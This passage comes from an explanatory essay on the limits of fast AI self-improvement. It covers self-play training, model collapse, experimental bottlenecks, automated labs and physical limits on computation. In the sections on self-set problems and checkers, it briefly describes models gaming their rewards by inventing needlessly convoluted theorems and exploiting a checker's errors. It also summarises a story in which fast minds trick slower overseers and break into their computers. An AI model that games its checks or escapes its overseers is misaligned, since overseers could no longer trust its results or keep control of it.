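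Anyone with a computer can check such a find. The web page *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists one of the three curves with 32 points on it, and a reader can put each point into the equation and test whether any of them follows from the others. But easy checking doesn't help anyone decide where to look. Picking three curves out of 10¹⁹ takes fewer than 200 bits, so all those checks together supplied less information than a typical sentence. Elkies's surface helped far more than the extra computing, because the searchers used it to choose which curves to try.

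Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, who helped find one of the three curves, told Quanta that settling this seems to need a "genuine new idea". There has been some progress of that kind. Since August, Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has found several surfaces besides Elkies's that yield high-rank curves. For decades, Elkies's was the only useful one.

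The Riemann proof needed a long chain of ideas, many of which Claude supplied. The curve searches, by contrast, mostly repeated one old idea and raised the record by three in 10¹⁹ attempts.

### Games and perfect play

A machine can also learn by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, and in 2017 it beat the strongest programs of the time at all three.

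AlphaZero used a neural network that suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. A search guided by the network then looked ahead from each position and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. After each game, AlphaZero trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the final result. The improved network then guided the next search, which found even better moves.

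AlphaZero needed no human games because the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. Its opponent was also always about as good as it was, so the results were hard to predict and it could learn from them.

This kind of learning has a limit. Chess has a finite number of positions, and each is a win, a loss or a draw if both sides play perfectly. Two perfect players would reach the same result every time, so the result would carry no information. In noughts and crosses, for example, two competent players always draw. Chess programs may stop improving long before they reach perfect play, but they cannot improve beyond it.

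### Problems that models set themselves

Mathematics and programming have no such end, which makes them attractive for a similar method. One model invents problems, the same model or another tries to solve them, and a computer checks the answers.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind around short computer programs. Each problem consists of a program, an input and the program's output. The model is given two of these and has to work out the third, or is given several inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Python runs the code to check that the problem makes sense and that the answer is right. The model gets a larger reward for inventing problems that it rarely solves, but no reward for problems that it always or never solves. Its only starting example was a program that returns its input unchanged.

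The training improved skills that the problems did not directly test. A coding model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) raised its average score on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, and on coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6. Larger models gained more, with overall gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. On tests close to the training problems, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

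"Zero" in the title means no extra training data. The models had already learned from a vast amount of human text before they set themselves any problems. Larger models gained more, which suggests that the method partly draws out abilities they already had, so it relies on much more prior knowledge than AlphaZero did.

In principle nothing limits this kind of learning, but in practice it tends to stall. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the stalling to the model that invents the problems. If that model is rewarded only for difficulty, it learns to write pointlessly complicated theorems. In the paper's runs, the share of invented theorems with an "or" in the conclusion rose from under 10% to over 80%, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. The solver learned less from these problems, even though it had more of them to practise on.

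To remedy this, they had the inventor write an easier problem related to a specific theorem that the solver had failed to prove, and a third copy of the model scored the result for relevance and elegance. They tried this on 3,323 theorems in Lean. After 6.3 million attempts, a model with 7 billion parameters had proved more of them than a related model with 671 billion parameters proved in four tries per theorem. Ordinary training, without invented problems, left 1,346 of the theorems unproved, and the new method eventually proved almost a tenth of those.

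Even so, the curve that Bailey and colleagues fitted to their results levels off at 67.1% of the theorems. Without the critic it levels off at 65.5%, and ordinary training reaches about seven points less than the full method. These limits apply to one small model on one set of problems, and a larger model might well go higher. People also had more influence on the system than "self-play" implies. The target theorems came mostly from human mathematics problems, and the researchers read the invented problems during a long test run and rewrote the critic's instructions to penalise the flaws they saw.

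*R-Diverse* (2026) describes a related problem, a "diversity illusion" in which new problems look different but exercise the same skills, or in which the system returns to old kinds of problem after a few rounds. Bringing in outside material can keep the problems varied. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes a system called SPICE that bases its questions on passages from existing texts. This helps, but the system is then no longer relying on thinking alone.

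### Models trained on their own output

Without a checker, a model that learns from its own output can get worse. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on text, had it write new text, trained the next model on that, and so on. After several generations the output was nonsense. Rare words and unusual facts tend to disappear first, because a finite sample often misses them, and once they are gone the next model can't recover them. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in each generation's training data, the models deteriorated only slightly.

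A calculation shows why keeping the original data matters. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people and calculates the average. She then invents 100 heights scattered around that average, averages those, and repeats. Each round adds a new sampling error, and after 100 rounds the typical error is about ten times the original one. If she instead keeps all the earlier heights and averages everything, the nth batch moves the average by only 1/n of a batch's sampling error, counting the real heights as the first batch. The squares of these fractions add up to 1 + ¼ + ⅑ + …, which stays below 1.65, so the typical error stays below 1.3 times the original however many rounds she does.

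Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit of this kind in 2024 for linear regression, a basic statistical method, and found similar behaviour in language models. Their result shows that such training need not end in collapse, but it gives no reason to expect improvement. In the example, the invented heights never bring the average closer to the truth, which would require measuring more people.

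Later methods are more sophisticated but can run into the same limit. One trains a model to distinguish human answers from those of its own previous version. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that this method provably converges to the distribution of the original data, so the model stops improving once it imitates its examples perfectly. The survey also reports that models in long conversations with themselves drift towards the same few patterns, whatever the topic.

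*Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested which kind of check keeps a self-teaching system stable. The experiments separately varied the gate that decides which invented problems enter the training data and the reward for answering them. With a strict gate, training stayed stable under every reward tested, even one for the model agreeing with itself. Without the gate, none of them prevented collapse. Giving the problem-inventor access to correct answers made things worse if the solver was still rewarded for self-agreement, because the inventor then concentrated on clean, simple problems, where the solver most quickly came to agree with itself for the wrong reasons.

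So a checker can help just by filtering out bad problems, without grading any answers. Absolute Zero uses Python both to filter problems and to grade answers.

### How much a checker supplies

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit of information on average, and only if a pass and a fail were equally likely. If an attempt had a 1% chance of passing, the verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, and at 0.1% it carries about 0.01. A pass at 0.1% carries about 10 bits, but it happens only about once in a thousand attempts. A model therefore learns almost nothing from problems that are far too hard for it.

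The verdicts on the 6.3 million attempts in the experiment by Bailey and colleagues therefore supplied at most 6.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. The model's 7 billion parameters take up about 18,000 times as much space if each is stored in 16 bits. So the verdicts changed how the model used its existing knowledge, and most of what it knew still came from its earlier training. A solver with limited computing power can learn from these bits, but the limit on what a closed system can add still applies.

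A million checkers, each giving one verdict per second, would supply at most 2.4 × 10¹² bits in four weeks, or about 300 gigabytes. That would be a great deal of guidance, but it would be finite, and some checks take much longer than a second. Rubinstein's most thorough check of the short Riemann proof took five hours.

Checkers vary greatly between fields:

| Field | What can check an answer | What the check can miss |
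|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | Nothing, but the game is finite |
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker | Whether the theorem is the intended one, or worth proving |
| Factoring and similar puzzles | A quick calculation | Very little |
| Programming | Running the code on tests | Cases that the tests leave out |
| Mathematics in ordinary language | A model trained to judge proofs | Errors that the judge also makes |
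| Natural science | Measurements, which need the outside world | Depends on the experiment |
| History, philosophy, literature | The opinions of people or models | Often there is no agreed answer |

The fields near the bottom of the table are hard for the inventor as well as the solver. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) explains that without a measure of success, a model cannot tell how hard its own questions are. It may swing between trivial questions and ones far too difficult to learn from. It also tends to choose neat, familiar tasks and neglect things like subtle metaphors and unusual paradoxes.

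An imperfect checker is still useful. If it is wrong at random a tenth of the time, each verdict can still carry about half a bit of information, and repeated checks will correct most of the errors. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a model trained against the checker will learn to exploit them, as the inventor of pointlessly complicated theorems did. Bailey and colleagues are still hopeful about fields outside formal mathematics, because people routinely learn from problems they set themselves, with only their own fallible judgement to check the answers.

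The Riemann proof has increased disagreement about how widely such methods will apply. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects them to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Williams thinks the skill may not extend far beyond abstract subjects, so models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky is right that AI research can be tested, since researchers can measure whether a new training method raises a model's score. But each test requires training a model, whereas a computer can check a proof directly. The score can also rise without the model getting better at anything beyond the test.

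## How far experiments would hold back a faster thinker

In most fields outside mathematics, testing an idea means measuring something, and thinking faster doesn't make the measurement finish sooner. Hutter considers a thinker that speeds up while its surroundings do not. It can think longer about each observation, but from its perspective the observations come further apart. In Hutter's reverse case, where only the surroundings speed up, the thinker receives more information before each decision, and its decisions are better informed but less carefully reasoned.

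As a thinker speeds up, it gets the same number of observations per day but can think more about each one, so it should learn at least as much per day as before. It learns less and less per hour of its own subjective time, but the claim about weeks is about calendar time. The question is how soon extra speed stops increasing what it learns per day.

A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person lives through a subjective year in about 32 seconds. To such a machine, ordinary events are extremely slow:

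| Event | Time on the wall clock | Time for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two frames of video | 1/60 of a second | 4.6 hours |
| A robot arm moves a tray | 1 second | 12 days |
| A yeast cell divides | 90 minutes | 170 years |
| A one-week experiment | 1 week | 19,000 years |
| The whole period of the claim | 4 weeks | 77,000 years |

A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person could do about 19,000 years' worth of human thinking while waiting for the result of a one-week experiment. In four weeks it could run only four such experiments in a row, the same number as a human laboratory that never paused between them.

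The literal reading fails for information about the world because instruments deliver data at a finite rate. A link that carries a gigabit per second delivers about 300 terabytes in four weeks, and by the data processing inequality, no amount of thought can extract more information about the source than those data contain. A faster link raises the total but leaves it finite. The number of rounds of self-improvement in that time is also finite if every round needs at least one test of some minimum length. The finite reading depends on how much waiting for experiments slows research.

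### The arithmetic of waiting

Thorstad's point about an algorithm with one slow step is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Let w be the share of research time that researchers now spend waiting on the world, and suppose that thinking becomes s times faster. Research as a whole then becomes S times faster, where

S = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If w is a tenth and thought becomes infinitely fast, the second term disappears and S is 10. The table gives some other cases.

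| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10× faster | Thinking 1,000× faster | Thinking infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 10% | 5.3× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 1% | 9.2× | 91× | 100× |
| 0.1% | 9.9× | 500× | 1,000× |

If a tenth of the time is spent waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times faster gives 99% of the possible gain, and any further increase in thinking speed adds almost nothing.

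Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but manufacturing, trials and authorisation took until December. A machine that designed the vaccine instantly would have brought it forward by at most two days.

However, the law assumes that faster researchers would keep running the same experiments in the same way. They might instead find quicker experiments, run more of them at once, or learn enough from old data to need fewer. Most of the disagreement about this premise is over how much they could do this.

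### The case that the world sets the pace

In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen criticised the philosopher David Chalmers's account of how AI could amplify its own intelligence. Heylighen holds that intelligence depends on rich, fast interaction with the world through senses and movement, so it could not arise in a closed system. He thinks superhuman intelligence can emerge only as a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the "Global Brain".

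Heylighen's doubt about how intelligence could arise applies only weakly here, because the claim starts with machines that already match human researchers, and an AI system with internet access and a laboratory can interact with the world, unlike a brain in a vat. But if he is right that intelligence grows through interaction, it can grow only as fast as the network around it, and much of that network moves at human speed.

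François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming tool Keras, made a broader version of the argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quotes it at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet compares improving only the brain to speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. He argues that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". He says that exceptionally intelligent people do not gain exceptional power over their circumstances, and that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts start to hold it back. He also thinks physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century.

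The computer scientist Nick Szabo argues that a program that tests its ideas in a simulation learns about the real world only as far as the simulation is accurate. He points to genetic programming, in which programs evolve by mutation and selection. After about twenty years it had produced roughly twenty useful inventions, mostly in electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. Szabo therefore expects fast progress where simulations are good and slow progress elsewhere, without runaway progress across all fields.

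### The case that experiments could go much faster

Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but he points out that this leaves open how much. An AI might take three days to learn to control an octopus's body, or three decades, and only the second would be much of an obstacle. He also rejects the argument from human genius. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, so his life is little evidence of what a mind like that could do.

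Yudkowsky then imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster and have computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI progress might become 50 times faster instead of a thousand. By Amdahl's law, this implies that about 1.9% of the work could not speed up at all. Making the researchers think a million times faster would then raise the overall speedup only from 50 to about 53. So even under this optimistic guess, for a field whose experiments run on computers, the speedup levels off unless the remaining 1.9% shrinks too.

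In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argue that delays from experiments would shrink as researchers became more intelligent. In their example, a researcher has to wait for a silicon crystal to grow before studying how to make a chip from it. A more intelligent researcher might devise tiny experiments that gave the same information sooner. On this view, how long an experiment takes depends partly on how clever the experimenter is, and nobody can tell in advance which delays are unavoidable. They add that nanometre-scale engineering could speed up many processes that are slow today.

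Loosemore and Goertzel also argue that experiments could probably run much faster than they do today. Companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, but not that nature is too slow. If experiments were already running as fast as possible, research would have reached two unrelated limits at the same time, one on the supply of researchers and one on the speed of experiments, which Loosemore and Goertzel find implausible.

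This is a good reason to expect faster experiments, but it does not show how much faster they could be. It also overlooks how laboratories spend money. A sensible manager hires researchers until spending on another salary would do no more good than spending on another machine, so a laboratory can easily be short of both researchers and experiments. If thinking suddenly became almost free, experiments would become the main constraint. Loosemore and Goertzel argue only for a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level. They suggest that a thousand years of science might arrive in one year, provided that experimental speed does not become a significant factor.

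Running experiments in parallel can save a lot of time. Suppose one of 1,024 chemicals is a poison, and testing a mixture takes a week. A researcher who halves the set with each test finds the poison in ten weeks. But the researcher could instead number the chemicals in binary and test ten mixtures at once, where the first contains every chemical whose first digit is 1, the second every chemical whose second digit is 1, and so on. After one week, the results give the poison's number, with a 1 for each poisonous mixture and a 0 for each harmless one. This works because the researcher can choose all ten tests in advance. When one result determines what to test next, as it often does in unfamiliar subjects, the tests have to be run one after another.

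Choosing experiments better can also speed up research. If one idea in a hundred works and a laboratory can test ten a year, it finds one that works about once a decade. If AI screens the ideas so that one in ten of those tested works, the laboratory succeeds about once a year without testing any faster. Screening can't increase the success rate more than a hundredfold, because by then every idea the laboratory tests works.

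### How much a few observations can reveal

Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" is perhaps the boldest answer to the shortage of observations. In it, the stars begin to flicker in a code that carries one bit per second. Humanity, far more intelligent in the story than in reality, receives about four million bits over a month and a half, and then nothing for ten years. By the time the next few messages arrive, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the senders' world. Their descendants eventually learn enough to trick the senders, break into their computers and build machines in their world. All of this takes three days for the senders, who think much more slowly than the humans.

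In the story, the humans stand for a fast AI and the senders stand for people. Yudkowsky accepts that data limits what anyone can infer, since one bit can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but he argues that human scientists come nowhere near that limit. Twenty ideal bits would single out one possibility in a million, and the first message contains about four million bits. If the laws of physics can be written in a few thousand bits, the amount of data is not what holds physicists back. He suggests that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

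titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, disputes the apple. The first few frames would reveal a lot, including that there are solid objects in three dimensions and that they accelerate. After that, each frame adds less, because frame 2,001 looks much as the first 2,000 would lead anyone to expect. The frames also contain almost nothing about why the apple falls. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly move towards each other, which seems to count against the idea that masses attract. In fact they do attract, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with less than three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on each of them billions of times harder.

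To measure that attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Evidence for general relativity was even harder to get. Astronomers had to track Mercury for centuries to notice that its orbit drifts from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century. To trick the reader, titotal illustrated the argument with computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass. The programs that drew them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could correctly infer either theory from the pictures.

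Yudkowsky is right about how much information ordinary data contains, but as titotal points out, most of it concerns things other than the laws of physics. A theory can be simple enough to guess and still be one of many that fit three frames equally well. But a human-level AI would have far more than three frames to work with. It would start with the whole scientific literature and huge archives of measurements, including Cavendish's and the astronomers'. titotal agrees that an AI could derive the laws of physics from the same experiments far faster than people did, though not without them.

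The fast thinker could therefore make a burst of discoveries in its first weeks from data that people already hold. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points out that even where physical experiments set the pace, AI can compare earlier results with new hypotheses on a scale no single researcher could manage, and so design a better next experiment. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much existing data can yield. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, but it learned to do so from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. Once the machines have worked through the existing data, any further discovery about the world has to wait for new measurements.

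### What can speed up and what can't

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg (2018) compares how much the processes that a fast machine depends on can speed up. Computing can still become many orders of magnitude faster. Communication can carry more data, but signals already travel at or near the speed of light, so they cannot arrive much sooner.

The faster a sensor takes readings, the less signal it collects in each one. Suppose a pixel in a camera collects 10,000 photons in a hundredth of a second, enough to measure the brightness to about 1%. If the camera takes pictures a million times faster, the pixel catches one photon in every hundred pictures. Measuring brightness well at that speed would take a brighter light or a larger sensor, however fast the mind using the camera. Moving parts are slower than sensors, and large parts are slower than small ones. Sandberg concludes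 that fast computing is most useful to small systems in bright, busy surroundings, which fits Loosemore and Goertzel's hope for tiny experiments.

Sandberg also warns that a machine can decide too early. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a message recalling the 1973 Yom Kippur War. He cites this as a case of trading programs misreading the news in a market where checking a signal takes too long. How fast it is sensible to act depends on how much uncertainty one can accept, and thinking faster does not supply the missing facts.

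How much this matters varies greatly from field to field.

**Cell growth.** Yeast can divide about every 90 minutes, which allows some 450 generations in four weeks. Human cells in a dish usually take around a day to divide, which allows about 28. Researchers can often avoid waiting for growth by measuring which genes a cell switches on within minutes of a treatment. But to learn whether a tissue stays healthy for a year, they have to observe it for a year or rely on a substitute measure.

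Suppose a clinical trial needs to observe 100 heart attacks, and 1% of participants would have one each year. The trial could follow 10,000 people for a year or about 130,000 people for four weeks. The larger trial works if the drug acts at once. If the benefit takes two years to appear, adding participants won't reveal it sooner. Measuring a substitute that changes faster, such as heart rhythm, can also mislead. In 1989, a large trial found that two drugs increased deaths among people who had had a heart attack, even though they suppressed irregular heartbeats, an effect doctors had taken as a sign of benefit.

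**Particle physics.** The Large Hadron Collider started up about fourteen years after its approval. AI could search its stored data more thoroughly, and perhaps design a cheaper successor. But if two theories make different predictions only at energies that no instrument has reached, AI could not use the stored data to decide between them.

A silicon wafer typically spends about three months in the factory. Loosemore and Goertzel's tiny experiments might teach an AI within days how to make a better chip, but a factory would still have to produce it. Unless factories became several times faster first, no advanced chip designed after human-level AI arrived would be ready within the four weeks.

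A good simulation can replace many experiments in circuit design, aerodynamics and parts of chemistry, because scientists know the equations. It cannot reveal an effect that its equations leave out. AI shortcuts have also disappointed some people who tried them. In Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, a researcher reports that AI methods for solving physical equations usually lost their advantage when compared with the best standard methods.

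The same article also discusses the 2.2 million crystal structures that DeepMind announced in 2023. Materials scientists who examined the compounds judged them mostly junk and suggested that DeepMind's paper contained no new materials. That may be too harsh, since by DeepMind's count outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. But that is only about one in 3,000, which gives an idea of how far computed candidates can outnumber those made in a laboratory.

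### When ideas outrun tests

If AI makes it easier to come up with ideas but no quicker to test them, untested ideas will pile up. Adding testing capacity will then help more than adding ideas. Loosemore and Goertzel observed in 2011 that companies run short of researchers rather than experiments, but this would no longer be true in a field with such a backlog.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for those who fund and regulate science. In Google's Co-Scientist, AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. According to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), human experts still chose which of its proposals to test in the laboratory.

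Biology also gives poorer feedback than mathematics, where checks cost almost nothing. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a biomedical test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. An AI scientist in this field has to learn from results that are rare, late and noisy, so it may need to repeat a test several times before trusting the result.

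### Laboratories that run themselves

Automation can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. A laboratory that works around the clock can operate 168 hours a week instead of about 40, so it can run roughly four times as many short experiments even if each takes as long as before. The University of Toronto alone has 50 "self-driving" laboratories, in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, according to the Acceleration Consortium's *Impact Report* (2026). The consortium says that one of its spin-off companies discovers cooling fluids for data centres about 100 times faster than conventional methods do. If that figure is right, four weeks of such a search would match almost eight years of conventional searching. But cooling fluids are a favourable case, because a laboratory can mix them and measure their properties quickly.

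Some systems now carry out the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment and back. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes the Swedish university's robot scientist, which studies baker's yeast. It combines language models with automated logical reasoning and draws on the yeast's genome, its metabolism and earlier studies. It identified open questions, recommended experiments to test them, evaluated the results and refined its knowledge.

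Zhang (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that Google has tested a similar loop, in which AI agents design molecules and a liquid-handling robot tries them out. The software continuously updates a model of the workbench, including the robot arm's position and the amount of liquid in each well. Before sending an instruction, it checks for collisions, mismatched containers and attempts to draw liquid from an empty well.

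In one search involving the protein myoglobin, the agents identified what looked like a better molecule. A control experiment then showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The agents changed their design rules, and the next round went better. More thinking about the first result might have raised doubts, but confirming them took another experiment. Google calls the system a research prototype, and people still review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot.

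People also still repair the robots. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run day and night on problems from batteries to cancer treatments. As the title suggests, these laboratories still depend on someone to step in when a machine gets stuck. For a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, an eight-hour wait for a graduate student to wake up would equal more than 900 years of human thinking. Better robots could remove that delay, but someone would have to build them first.

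### A century of progress in a decade

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress within a decade, even after allowing for experiments and equipment.

They first calculate as if progress depended on thinking alone. With diminishing returns included, a century of progress in ten years would take roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort. They then raise the requirement tenfold, to ten thousandfold, to make up for physical bottlenecks. In their most cautious projection, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, so the target looks easy to reach.

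The allowance for bottlenecks is the weak part of this calculation, because it assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing experiments at a fixed rate. Under Amdahl's law it can't, because the steps that thinking doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Doing a century of research in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, which is impossible if more than a tenth of research time is spent on waiting that nobody can shorten.

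MacAskill and Moorhouse have other arguments that the wait for experiments would shrink or matter less. First, overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance quickly while drug trials and particle physics stayed slow. Second, abundant thinking would make experiments far more productive. If laboratory time were the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research to planning each experiment and analysing its results. Third, they expect people, and later robots, to move into laboratory work because it would be valuable. Fourth, AI researchers would have advantages that people lack, such as expertise in many fields at once.

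The argument from averages is convincing for knowledge in general but less so for technology. If half of all fields advanced a hundred times faster and the rest did not change speed, the average would be about fifty times faster. But a new medicine or reactor needs results from several fields, so it has to wait for the slowest. The argument about better experiments is stronger, and the self-driving laboratories give it some early support. Ten years would also be enough time to build many more of these laboratories.

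Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar estimate for biology and medicine, which depend heavily on experiments. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in these fields into 5 to 10, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). FutureTech agrees that AI will transform science but is undecided about claims of that size.

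Both estimates describe research at about ten times its usual speed, as in Ord's example of nine months' progress in four weeks. Fitting the whole century into four weeks would require research to run about 1,300 times as fast as now. However fast the machines thought, this would be possible only if unavoidable waiting took up less than two minutes of a researcher's forty-hour week.

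## Physical limits on storing and processing information

Even a machine that didn't need experiments would need matter to store its results, and time and energy to compute them. Physicists have found limits on how much information any machine can store and how fast it can process it, given its size and energy. These limits rule out infinite information within weeks, but they are so far above what present computers can do that an intelligence explosion could go very far before reaching them.

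### How many bits a region can hold

In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a system's size and energy limit how much information it can contain. If a system has total energy E and fits inside a sphere of radius R, it can hold at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Matter counts as energy, by E = mc², so one kilogram inside a sphere with a radius of one metre can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits. Infinite storage would need infinite energy or an infinite radius.

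The argument came from black holes. A system's entropy measures how many bits it would take to describe its exact microscopic state, and by the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never falls. If someone lowers a box of data into a black hole, the outside world loses the box's entropy, and the hole gains entropy in proportion to the growth of its surface area, which depends on the box's size and energy. If the box held more bits than the formula allows, total entropy would fall, violating the second law.

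Whether the Bekenstein bound holds depends on how its radius, energy and entropy are defined. *The Bekenstein Bound* (Page, 2018) collects counterexamples to many of the possible definitions. Some ignore the energy of the container's walls. Others assume a huge number of particle types, which add possible states without adding energy. The radius is also hard to define, because a quantum particle of limited energy always has some chance of being outside any given sphere. About ten years earlier, Horacio Casini had proved one version of the bound, which measures energy and entropy relative to empty space.

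These problems hardly matter for a large computer. In one example Page worked out, the bound fails only where it would allow less than about 0.0002 of a bit. For a fixed set of particle types, Page expects the bound to hold once the size and energy are large enough.

It is also unclear which kinds of information the bound covers. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, modeled a sender who can use all of space and a receiver who can reach only part of it. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound, but the number of "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource useful for checking whether two quantum states match, could grow without limit as the number of particle types grew. When Hayden and Wang restricted the sender's space and energy as well, the bound held for zero-bits too. A computer that writes and reads its memory in one place seems closer to this restricted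 case.

Another limit applies however much mass the machine contains. The most entropy that fits in a region is that of the largest black hole that fits there, as Yurtsever (2019) explains in *Fundamental limits on information processing from black-hole thermodynamics*. For a region with surface area A this gives

I = c³A / (4Għ ln 2)

bits, where G is the gravitational constant. That is about 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre, or 1.7 × 10⁷⁰ bits for a sphere with a radius of one metre. Reaching it would take a black hole with more than a hundred times the mass of the Earth.

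### How fast a given amount of energy can compute

To compute, a machine has to change its state, and rapid change takes energy. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system with average energy E takes at least

t = h / 4E

to reach a completely distinct state, where h is Planck's constant. Two states are completely distinct if some measurement could tell them apart with certainty. The theorem assumes an isolated system and counts energy from the lowest level the system can have.

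The proof uses the overlap between a quantum state at the start and the same state after time t. If the state is a superposition of energy levels Eₙ with probabilities pₙ, the overlap S is the sum of pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ), and the two states are completely distinct when S is zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every term shows that the real part of S is at least 1 − 4Et/h plus 2/π times the imaginary part. When S is zero, both parts are zero, so t must be at least h/(4E).

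One joule therefore allows about 6 × 10³³ changes per second if the system only alternates between two states. A long computation has to pass through many different states, which halves the maximum to about 3 × 10³³. Using many processors doesn't raise the total, because each gets a smaller share of the energy and runs more slowly. Real machines would also fall short of this maximum. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a system can never quite reach the limit if noise gives every possible state some probability.

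*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) showed that a computation does not need a new distinct state for each step. Many writers have assumed that it does, and so have treated the theorem as a limit on computing speed. In Jordan's design, a quantum clock records which step the computation has reached. The clock starts as a wave spread over a run of idle steps as long as the computation itself, then moves through the working steps and into another run of idle ones. The wave always overlaps heavily with its position a moment earlier, so the system passes through only about three distinct states, however many steps the computation has.

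So energy alone does not limit computing speed, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) gives the same warning. But Jordan thinks physics is unlikely to allow unlimited speed. His design needs ever stronger forces between its parts to become arbitrarily fast on a fixed amount of energy, and he leaves open whether another design could avoid this. A minimum distance d between neighbouring bits would also limit speed, because they cannot affect each other in less than d/c. The energy formula is still a useful estimate, but a firm limit on speed needs this further assumption.

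### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The basic laws of physics never destroy information, so when a computer erases a bit, the information must go somewhere, usually into the random motion of molecules. Many ordinary operations also lose information. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so nobody can work out from a 0 which pair went in. A NOT gate loses nothing, because its output always reveals its input.

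A data centre that uses one gigawatt, roughly the size of the largest AI sites that companies have been planning for 2026, consumes 2.4 × 10¹⁵ joules in four weeks. At 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, that is enough energy to erase at most about 8 × 10³⁵ bits. Using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, would raise the limit only to about 10⁴⁴ bits. Erasing infinitely many bits would take infinite energy.

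Refrigeration doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit at 3 kelvin releases a hundredth as much heat as at 300 kelvin, but a refrigerator has to use energy to move that heat into a room at 300 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the lower temperature saves.

Still, 8 × 10³⁵ is an extremely high limit on finite growth. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. If each operation erased one bit, a one-gigawatt data centre running at Landauer's limit could match about 35 trillion brains, even at the higher rate.

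### What the speed of light rules out

The speed of light limits how much of a computer can work together. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), the example is the H100 chip, which runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. Light travels only 16 centimetres in one of those cycles. In a time t, a signal can reach at most the bits inside a sphere of radius ct, which is

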